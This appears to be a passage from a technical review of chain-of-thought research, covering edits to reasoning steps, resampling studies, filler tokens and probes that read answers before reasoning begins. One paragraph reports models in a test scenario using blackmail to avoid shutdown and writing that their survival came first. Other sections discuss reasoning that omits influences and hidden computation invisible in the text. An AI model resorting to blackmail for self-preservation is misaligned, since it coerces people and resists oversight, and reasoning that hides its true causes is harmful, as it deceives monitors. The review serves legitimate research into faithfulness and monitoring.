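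In the overwriting experiment, researchers changed one number in a finished chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Multiplying 8493 by 7 starts with 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. They changed the carry to 4, so the next step should give 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65. The model's answer changed accordingly, from 59,451 to 59,471. In a longer multiplication such as 8493 × 8877, the extra 20 would raise the final sum from 75,392,361 to 75,392,381.

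The model's final answer matched the wrong answer calculated from the changed step in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplications, or 74%. Nearly half of the mismatches involved shortcuts. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still answered 7,967,000, presumably because it had learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1.

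The success rate was higher on the grids. This may be partly due to the task, because changing a cell off the best path should not change the answer, and an unchanged answer then counts as a success.

These results are good evidence that a transformer can use tokens the way a program uses variables. But Zhu and colleagues trained their model only on correct chains in one fixed format, so this training gave it no practice in correcting errors. A general chat model has more ways to respond to a wrong number.

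### True and decorative steps

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao and colleagues tried to find out which sentences in ordinary mathematical solutions affect the answer. After a given step, they add the words "The final result is" and record the probability $p$ of the answer that the model gave at the end of its full chain. They repeat this with altered numbers in the step, in all the steps before it, or in both. With $s$ for the step, $C$ for the earlier steps and a prime for an altered version, the True-Thinking Score is

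$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(C,s) - p(C,s')\big| + \big|p(C',s) - p(C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is intact. The second shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier numbers are unreliable. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a noticeable effect "true thinking" and steps with almost none "decorative". Their rough cutoff is 0.005, meaning that altering the step changes the probability by half a percentage point on average.

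On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored below that threshold. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion weights, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Steps with a large effect were rare in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model the researchers examined most closely. On AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. The share of steps that count as causal therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

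One of their examples suggests that the method classifies steps as decorative too readily. A model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were also altered. But the earlier steps already ended in "cot *x*", which would have stayed intact because the researchers alter only numbers in those steps. The model could therefore copy the answer from there.

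A second experiment is more convincing because it removes many steps at once. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions and asked for the answer again, most of the accuracy remained. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 solutions with low-scoring steps removed. Its solutions to MATH problems shrank from 732 to 488 tokens on average, and accuracy stayed at 88%. Evidently, many low-scoring steps could be removed together, so they were not dispensable only because other steps in the chain could replace them.

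### Resampling the rest of the chain

The score measures the answer the model gives right after a step, so it can miss the step's effect on later reasoning. A sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal first" contains no result, so it is of little use to a model that has to answer immediately, but it may still determine everything the model writes next.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured such delayed effects by letting the model finish. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. They kept the replacements $T$ that differed enough in meaning and compared the distributions of final answers:

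$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the sentence and $A'$ is the final answer without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the distributions of $A$ and $A'$ are the same and grows as they differ more.

In one problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and the leading zero does not count, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning initially pointed to 20. In its thirteenth sentence it began converting the number to decimal, and much later it reached 419,430 and the correct answer. Resampling showed a steep rise in accuracy at the thirteenth sentence, but forcing an immediate answer at each sentence did not reveal that rise.

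Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence is more likely to change the outcome than on a problem the model always solves. Across 20 solutions, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt ranked highest in importance. When the model was forced to give an answer, calculations ranked highest instead.

In a follow-up, Macar and colleagues found that many sentences in a chain can each have a small influence on the answer. They used 40 exam questions with a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. For each question, they picked a chain in which the model chose that option without mentioning the professor. They then removed the remark, added the chain's first sentence after the question, then its first two sentences, and so on, and generated 100 continuations from each version.

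The model chose the wrong option more often as more of the chain was pasted in, and usually no single sentence caused a sudden jump. Editing one sentence at a time would have revealed little, even though the chain as a whole carried the remark's effect.

In the same study, some sentences that looked important had little effect on the models' behavior. Four reasoning models played an assistant that could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and they sometimes wrote in their chains of thought that their own survival came first. Only one to four rounds of resampling permanently removed these statements, and removing them hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

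### Reasoning models and repair

Models trained specifically for long reasoning are particularly robust to changes in their written steps. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit at five points in the chains of nine such models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The edits included inserting a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, the opening of an unrelated chain or a paragraph from Wikipedia. After each edit, the model continued the chain eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the answers were correct.

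Most models recovered almost every time. When a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War appeared in the middle of a number puzzle, one model wrote that the paragraph was irrelevant and continued solving the puzzle. Expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", made up about 15% of sentences in unedited chains. They became much more frequent after most edits and returned to the normal level within about five sentences.

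Paraphrase was the exception, lowering accuracy more consistently than any other edit. It removed much of the expressed doubt from the text, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the edit came early, most of the chains also became about 60% shorter. Lanham and colleagues had found paraphrase harmless, but their model wrote about four sentences per question and presumably did little checking that a paraphrase could reduce.

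Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt helps by adding "Wait" right after the edit on a set of logic problems. This raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening early in the chain. The gain was less than one point when the edit was a wrong step, perhaps because the models already recovered from most wrong steps without help.

In another test, one model continued another's chain from about 30% of the way through. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was robust in 65.3% of cases when continuing its own chains and in 67.1% when continuing those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B was robust in 97.1% of cases when continuing the small model's chains and in 99.3% when continuing its own. At that stage, the outcome depended much more on which model finished the chain than on which model had started it.

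The researchers used only problems that all their models had solved correctly. This favours recovery, because a model that can solve a problem from scratch can do without one of the written steps. The selection does not make the result wrong.

### Difficulty and position

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared easier and harder tasks. Using only questions the model had first answered correctly, they altered one step, deleted the rest and let the model continue. The table gives the share of cases in which the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

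| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The two ordinary chat models followed errors in the written steps more often on tasks that were harder for them. The reasoning model rarely followed errors on any task, even though its accuracy was low on two of the three. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain the results, and training in self-correction probably matters too.

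The BBH figure for Gemma is likely too high. Two people checked a random sample of the labels and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic method. They found 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the tasks stayed the same.

The kind of edit mattered as well, since an edit had little effect unless it damaged something the model needed for that problem. On the BBH task with long arithmetic expressions, Gemma followed a changed number in 64.5% of cases but a misleading sentence in only 18.6%. On logic and counting tasks, changed numbers also had little effect (18.9% and 16.2%).

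Within MMLU, the share ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, even though all questions have four options and Jia and Mu made the same kinds of edit throughout. Some of these edits assert that a wrong option is clearly correct. A factual question leaves nothing to calculate, so a model that then chooses that option may be following the assertion rather than using a step as an intermediate result.

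Studies also seem to disagree about where in the chain an edit does the most damage. Jia and Mu found that models followed 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% of errors three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early edits did more harm. But in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, later steps had higher scores on average.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to the highest-scoring wrong one, with and without a corrupted step. Corrupting a step likewise had the largest effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and little effect after that.

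The difference probably comes from whether the model continues reasoning after the edit. Both studies that found early edits more harmful let it continue, so an early error could spread through many later steps. The other two took the model's answer at the point of the edit. Early in a chain, the model has few results to base an answer on, whereas a late step often contains nearly everything it needs. Ye and colleagues also deleted all steps after the corrupted one, so some of the effect they measured may come from the missing text.

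### What an unchanged answer proves

Ye and colleagues also report the most extreme case of insensitivity, in Gemma-2-9B. The model solved 99% of a set of logic puzzles, and corrupting its steps increased its preference for the correct answer by 52.5% on their scale. They conclude that the chain was a rationalisation after the fact. The result shows that Gemma did not need intact steps to prefer the correct answer, but it may still have used them in the undisturbed run because they were available.

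If changing a step leaves the answer the same, this generally proves only that the model could reach the answer another way, such as by redoing the damaged step from the question. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single step rarely changed the answer, even when the step was important, and attributes this to redundancy in the chain. It also reports that some edits greatly changed the hidden states at later steps, so a model can process an altered step and still reach the same answer.

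The text that follows an edit can show whether the model reacted to it, but classifying that text can be unreliable. Jia and Mu took the cases in which Gemma did not follow the inserted error and had a language model label each one as silent bypass or open self-correction. The share labeled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions.

A model might also use its tokens without their ordinary meaning. It might need only the extra positions, in which case changing the content would make no difference. Or it might use a private code, like the shifted list of Catalan numbers in the example from Levy and colleagues. Changing a number in such a list would change the answer, so an edit that changes the answer does not prove that the words mean what they appear to mean.

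Paraphrasing the written steps is a partial test for a code hidden in their wording, and the results of Lanham and colleagues are evidence against such a code in the model they studied. But a paraphrase normally keeps the numbers, so it cannot detect a code in which the numbers stand for something else.

The best evidence that a model reads its written steps with their ordinary meaning is an edit that leads to the specific wrong answer that meaning predicts. When Bao and colleagues scrambled the digits on GSM8K, accuracy fell sharply, which shows that the digits mattered but not how the model read them. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 2 to 4, the result rose by exactly 20, as it would if the model had read the 4 as a carry of four.

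## What extra tokens without content do

Unlike most edits to written steps, filler tokens can test reading (d), the claim that the answer depends only on which tokens the model wrote, because a row of dots contains no information about the question. Filler adds no serial depth, so any gain from it must come from parallel computation at the extra positions or from side effects of the longer input.

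### Early failures and special training

Filler tokens did not help in the first experiments. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots, and their model did no better than when it answered directly. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, put unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before the answer and found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit either.

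Models can learn to use such tokens, however. Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained models with a special pause token. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models improved on a range of benchmarks when the pauses were present from the start of training, but results were mixed when they were added only during fine-tuning. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, list other invented tokens with a similar role, such as "gist tokens", whose hidden states store a summary of a longer text. Their own method trains a model to reason in abstract tokens, which are not strictly filler because the model chooses them and their sequence can carry information.

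Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a problem on which dots should help. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every column. The answer is yes for 01, 10, 73 and 27, because the last three add up to 10 in each column. One way to solve this is to add up every pair and then check whether a third string cancels the sum. The pairs don't depend on one another, so a model could work on a different pair at each dot.

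Pfau and colleagues' model had four layers and 34 million weights. With lists of six strings, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve strings, it reached 100% with dots but only 66% without them, close to guessing, even though the version without dots made five times as many passes through the training data. To check that the dots held useful results, they froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original 184.

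Training the models to use the dots was hard. When Pfau and colleagues used only examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than with no extra tokens. The models needed a mixture in which half of the examples had the pair sums written out. Written solutions in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones failed to teach the use of dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary chains of thought are mostly of that kind, so models trained on ordinary text seemed unlikely to learn to use extra tokens this way.

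In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) applied the logit lens to a model of the same size on the same task. In the first two layers, the top predictions at the dots were mostly numbers from the solution. Dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated the fourth, where a number from the solution often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model computes the steps early and then overwrites them with dots. But half of the training examples had the steps written out, so the second-ranked numbers may partly reflect what the model had learned to write there. The lists also had only seven strings, and a model may not need any dots for lists that short.

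### Gains without special training

By late 2025, some large commercial models benefited from filler that nobody had trained them to use. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. The filler condition added counting after the problem, from 1 to 100 for arithmetic and from 1 to 300 for the competition problems. Another condition presented the problem ten times for arithmetic and five times for the competition problems.

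| Model | Arithmetic: direct | With filler | With repeats | Competition: direct | With filler | With repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 59% | 60% | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 32% | 68% | 46–47% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 26% | 33% | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 18% | 17% | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 15% | 16% | 32% | 33% | 36% |
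| GPT-4o | 15% | 14% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 19% |

Older and weaker models mostly gained nothing. The earliest model with a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus, which Greenblatt tested only with repeats. More filler was not always better. Opus 4.5 did best on arithmetic when the filler counted to 100 and lost about three points when it counted to 1,000. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score by 21 points, while repeats raised it by 15.

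Repeating the question helped more reliably than adding filler, especially in weaker models. Qwen3-235B gained about four points from repeats on the competition problems, but its gain from filler was too small to distinguish from chance. A June 2026 study of the length of tasks models can do without CoT also found almost no effect from filler but some gain from repeating the question. MacCormick's *Summary of Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* reports that Google researchers saw gains from repetition in all seven models they tested with explicit reasoning turned off. Greenblatt notes that those tests apparently did not force an immediate answer, so some of the models may have written out steps anyway.

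Repeating a question adds no new facts, but the repeated tokens have content, so they are not pure filler. The model has already read the whole question when it reaches the repeat, and can process each part in light of the rest. A gain from repetition is therefore weaker evidence about (d) than a gain from dots.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, line breaks, dots and similar characters into prompts for models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The smallest, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained the most, up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, while the larger ones gained little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only very capable models can use filler. But 12.4 points is the best result from many combinations of character and length, and no single combination suited all models. Beyond about 1,000 extra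 tokens, accuracy on these questions nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing among four options.

### Reading and moving the values at the dots

An accuracy score cannot show what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues examined the hidden states of two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks that each have a known intermediate value:

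- *One-fact addition*: the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The model has to recall 35 and add.
- *Two-fact addition*: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6).
- *Letter position*: the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The model has to recall Chandigarh.
- *Systems of equations*: a list of made-up variables, some defined in terms of others, and a question about one of them. Everything the model needs is in the prompt.

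For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model could recall when asked for them alone. Each prompt had five solved examples, which also contained filler in the filler conditions. The table gives accuracy without filler and with a filler length that worked well.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Two-fact addition | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
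| Letter position | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Systems of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains on one-fact addition, but scrambled sequences of numbers or letters did about ten points worse. Filler before the question did not help. On two-fact addition, counting turned 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so it must also have turned some right answers wrong. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on letter position and nothing on addition.

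These models were not trained to reason at length. Kimi K2.5 was, and filler also helped it when its written reasoning was suppressed, raising accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. When instructed to write the filler itself before answering, it wrote only filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting.

Brauer and colleagues also measured the model's attention. Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek V3's answer gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question and most of the rest to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, it gave 3–4% to the question at the same layer and 13–18% to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question and to each other, so information could flow from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

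The logit lens identified some of that information. In two-fact addition with ten dots, the first atomic number was easiest to read near the start of the filler and the second somewhat later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so in most failures the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them. The sum was among the two highest-ranked numbers in 22% of correct cases and only 2% of wrong ones.

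To find out whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues transplanted parts of the KV cache. They paired one-fact questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, one question could ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the other for the atomic number of silicon plus 93. They ran the model on both, with 100 dots after each question, and replaced the keys and values at the dots in one run (the target) with those from the other (the donor). This changed only the stored results of the layers' computation at the dots, while every token in the target run stayed the same.

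Over 500 pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in the target run's list of possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where it had been right in the donor run and wrong in the target run.

The first result is strong evidence that the dots carry information about the particular question, because the answer that moved up the list of about 129,000 tokens was the donor's. The second shows that the dots have limited control over the answer, probably because the answer position could still attend to the original question and so received conflicting information. On systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to 15. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's in only 6%, so the transplant disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced the result.

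A further test makes it unlikely that transplanting states from any other question would have had the same effect. For two-fact addition with 50 dots, Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions that differed in only one of the two elements. When the first element differed, transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens had found the first atomic number moved it up 65, and transplanting the other 41 moved it by 12. The pattern was similar for the second element, so the positions where a value was readable were largely the ones that affected the answer.

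These shifts refute (d), at least for these prompts. But a dot's identity carries no useful information, so the model can only use the hidden states at that position. When the written token is "35", the value is available from both the token and the hidden states, and a model might rely mainly on the token. Testing this requires transplants at real reasoning tokens.

### How dots differ from written steps inside the model

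Brauer and colleagues also compared the same model with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps. They used systems of equations, averaging over 500 problems for each condition. In one example, the model has to start with a variable equal to 50, double it to 100, subtract 21 to get 79, double that to 158 and subtract 29 to get 129.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through this chain in a single forward pass at the answer position. The logit lens showed the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread out over the filler positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

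A model has to form a value before it can write it, so the last finding alone is not surprising. The contrast with the dots is more informative, because with dots the whole chain was readable before the model had written any of it. This fits the depth argument, because dots, unlike a written 79, do not return a result to the first layer.

So the dots seem to extend the model's ordinary way of answering directly rather than work like a silent chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues caution that this evidence is a visual comparison on one task, not a measurement showing that the two methods use different algorithms.

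It is less clear why spreading the work across positions helps so much if the model can already do it in one. It may help because the question comes last. Positions before the question have no information about which variable matters, so without filler the model can work on the right one only at the last few positions. Dots after the question add many more positions where it can do this. That would also explain why filler before the question doesn't help.

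### A gain that does not need the question

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports less consistent results across 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, animal names, US states and the word "pause". The table shows results for six models given ten solved examples, with and without counting from 1 to 100 as filler.

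| Model | Arithmetic expressions | Four-digit multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest apparent gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. When the model had to produce the counting itself, about 90% of its outputs contained written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, and the problems that remained were probably easier.

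The effect also depended on the kind of filler, but which kinds helped was not consistent. On multiplication, the types that harmed Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when there were five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B normally solved 90.6% of these problems, but its accuracy fell to almost zero after lists of animals, fruits or colours. After these lists, it wrote very long replies instead of short answers, so the score is a poor measure of its ability to multiply.

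To find out what differed inside the model, the researchers compared two kinds of filler while Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped little. At layer 75, a probe trained on the average hidden state over the filler predicted the right answer 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. The probe did about as well without filler as with Fibonacci numbers, and guessing would give 20%.

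Baherwani and colleagues also copied hidden states from animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them at any tested layer up to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying them at layer 70 or above recovered none. They take this to mean that the benefit arises in early layers. But replacing hidden states at the bottom of the network is almost the same as replacing the tokens, so we would expect high recovery there regardless of which layers produce the benefit. The failure at high layers is more informative because it suggests that the information from the filler has already reached later positions by then.

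The most important result for (d) came from blocking attention. On multiplication without solved examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% with no filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. The researchers then stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Accuracy was 60.7%, so almost all of the gain remained. In a second set of runs, accuracy was 41.8% with no filler, 47.2% with counting, and 48.8% with counting and the block.

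With that block, the hidden states at the filler tokens are essentially the same for every question, so they cannot contain information about the two numbers, such as a product or a carry. The improvement therefore did not come from work on the problem at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or change the effect of token positions.

Other masks gave no clear pattern. Stopping the filler tokens from attending to each other lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%. Blocking only the question lowered it from 50.4% to 49.5%. With 1,000 problems per run, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

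### Extra computation, attention shifts and cues

Filler tokens could raise a model's score in at least three ways. The model may compute something about the question at the extra positions. The filler may change how the model divides its attention, which could help even if the model computes nothing useful at those positions. Or the filler may act as a cue, for instance that the question is hard and a correct answer is expected.

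A reader of Greenblatt's post raised the last possibility, and Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5. The model solved 45.2% of the competition problems with no filler.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as distractor tokens | 51.1% |
| The description, but no filler | 45.8% |

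Nearly all of the difference came from the filler rather than the description. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result for the same model on multiplication. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points when the prompt mentioned it and by 9.0 when it did not. Repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6 points.

This rules out the instruction as the cause, but the filler itself could still be a cue. The effect of the filler's position is harder to explain that way. A general signal that accuracy matters should also work before the question, whereas extra computation on the question cannot start until the model has read it. An attention shift might also depend on position, so comparing positions does not distinguish it from extra computation.

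In DeepSeek V3, it mattered which question the transplanted dots came from, especially at the positions where the relevant number was readable. It should not have mattered if the dots merely drew attention away from something distracting. Extra computation is therefore the best explanation of at least part of the gain for this model and these tasks. The size of that part is unknown, since Brauer and colleagues did not report what happens when the dots cannot attend to the question. If blocking that attention lowered accuracy on systems of equations from 61% back to about 31%, the whole gain would depend on what the model reads from the question at the dots.

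The masking result concerns a different model and a gain of only about four points, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Qwen3-235B also gained nothing measurable from counting in Greenblatt's tests, so it may make little use of filler for computation. If so, smaller effects of attention and position would be the main ones. Baherwani and colleagues mention a study by Shi and colleagues (2025) that attributes gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in the activations of the MLP layers and reproduces those gains by intervening in the running model. A better score after adding filler is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning. Researchers also have to show that the filler positions contain information about the question and that the answer depends on it.

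It is also unexplained why some models compute at filler positions without being trained to. This ability does not seem easy to teach. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with rewards for correct answers after filler. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits on multiplication, but gained no lasting advantage from them. Fine-tuning on examples also failed.

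Extra positions alone could provide some of the benefit of written steps, but how much depends on the problem. In a second task from Pfau and colleagues, a model counted pairs of digit strings that cancel out. The digits were disguised by a shift revealed only at the end. The best models scored 78.7% with no extra tokens, 93.6% with filler (the disguised strings again, with dots between them) and 95.1% with written steps. Filler thus provided about nine tenths of the gain from written steps on this task, which splits into independent parts.

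On Greenblatt's competition problems, by contrast, Opus 4.5 went from 45.2% to 51.0% with filler and to 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 reasoning tokens. Filler gave only about an eighth of the full gain, and the rest required tokens with content.

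## Whether the answer is fixed before the steps are written

On Greenblatt's competition problems, most of the gain from written steps required tokens with content, but that may not be true of every question. If a model's answer is fixed before it writes the first step, the steps cannot have produced it. Lanham and colleagues call such steps post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning that comes after a conclusion "has already been guaranteed".

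The word "settled" can describe several situations. In the cafeteria problem, the hidden state at the end of the question might only make some answers more likely, such as small numbers. It might hold a guess of 9 that the model would drop if its steps led to a different answer. Or the layers might already have done both calculations, which is the only case where nothing is left to work out. A successful probe does not by itself distinguish these cases.

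### Causes that the text leaves out

The first evidence came from what models wrote rather than from their hidden states. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for example by ordering the options so that the answer to every worked example was (A). Cox's blog post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* (2025) recounts that the models changed their answers and wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the bias. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues later found that when reasoning models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time.

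A model's written steps can leave out something that influenced its answer, even if the answer wasn't fixed in advance. In Macar and colleagues' experiment with the professor's favoured option, for example, the unmentioned remark biased the steps, which then biased the answer. To find out whether a model has an answer before it writes the steps, researchers have to examine its hidden states at that point.

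### Probing before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, did this for five small chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They used four sets of yes/no questions, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sport. Each prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and they took the hidden state $h$ at the final colon. Their probe is the difference between two averages over 500 training questions:

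$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average state before chains of thought that ended in "yes", and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ is the average before those that ended in "no". A new question gets a higher score the more closely its $h$ aligns with $w$.

Cox and colleagues measured success by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range over the five models. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct responses per model and task, in which they replaced the steps with dots or with an altered version that implied the opposite answer.

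| Task | AUC before the first step | Accuracy gain from CoT (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

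The probe did worst on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B also gained the most from writing steps (from 65.4% to 89.6%). Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers while writing. That is plausible, but two of the Qwen models never changed a logical deduction answer when dots replaced their steps, although the probe had predicted their answers poorly. The probe reads one position in a simple way, whereas the model can still compute at later positions before it answers. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that the model needed its steps.

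A CoT prompt can be useful even when the probe's AUC is high. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on anachronisms rose from 75.2% with a direct prompt to 87.0% with a CoT prompt, even though the probe predicted the final answers almost perfectly before the first step. Perhaps the model had information that it used poorly with the direct prompt, or the worked examples in the CoT prompt helped it interpret the question.

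Reasoning models can also show signs of a choice before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would call a tool (an external program such as a calculator). The probes' AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in over 80% of cases. Much of this choice depends on whether the prompt lists a suitable tool, so a model may need little serial computation to make it.

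### Steering towards the other answer

A prediction might rely on something that correlates with the answer without causing it. To test this, Cox and colleagues added or subtracted $w$ in the hidden states to push the models from a correct answer to the opposite one. Steering changed the answer in more than half of cases. However, a model whose reasoning had broken down completely would also get about half of yes/no questions wrong, and strong steering did make many responses unreadable. The comparison with random directions of the same size is stronger evidence. Those directions changed fewer answers than $w$ did, and the gap was widest in the two largest models.

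Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the reasoning of models that had switched to the wrong answer. In a random sample of 200 such responses, the labels were:

- 108 responses in which the model stated something false and the conclusion did not follow either (hallucination);
- 47 in which it stated something false that supported the new answer (confabulation);
- 40 in which it stated only true things and then drew the wrong conclusion (non-entailment);
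- 5 that the labelling model wrongly judged to be sound.

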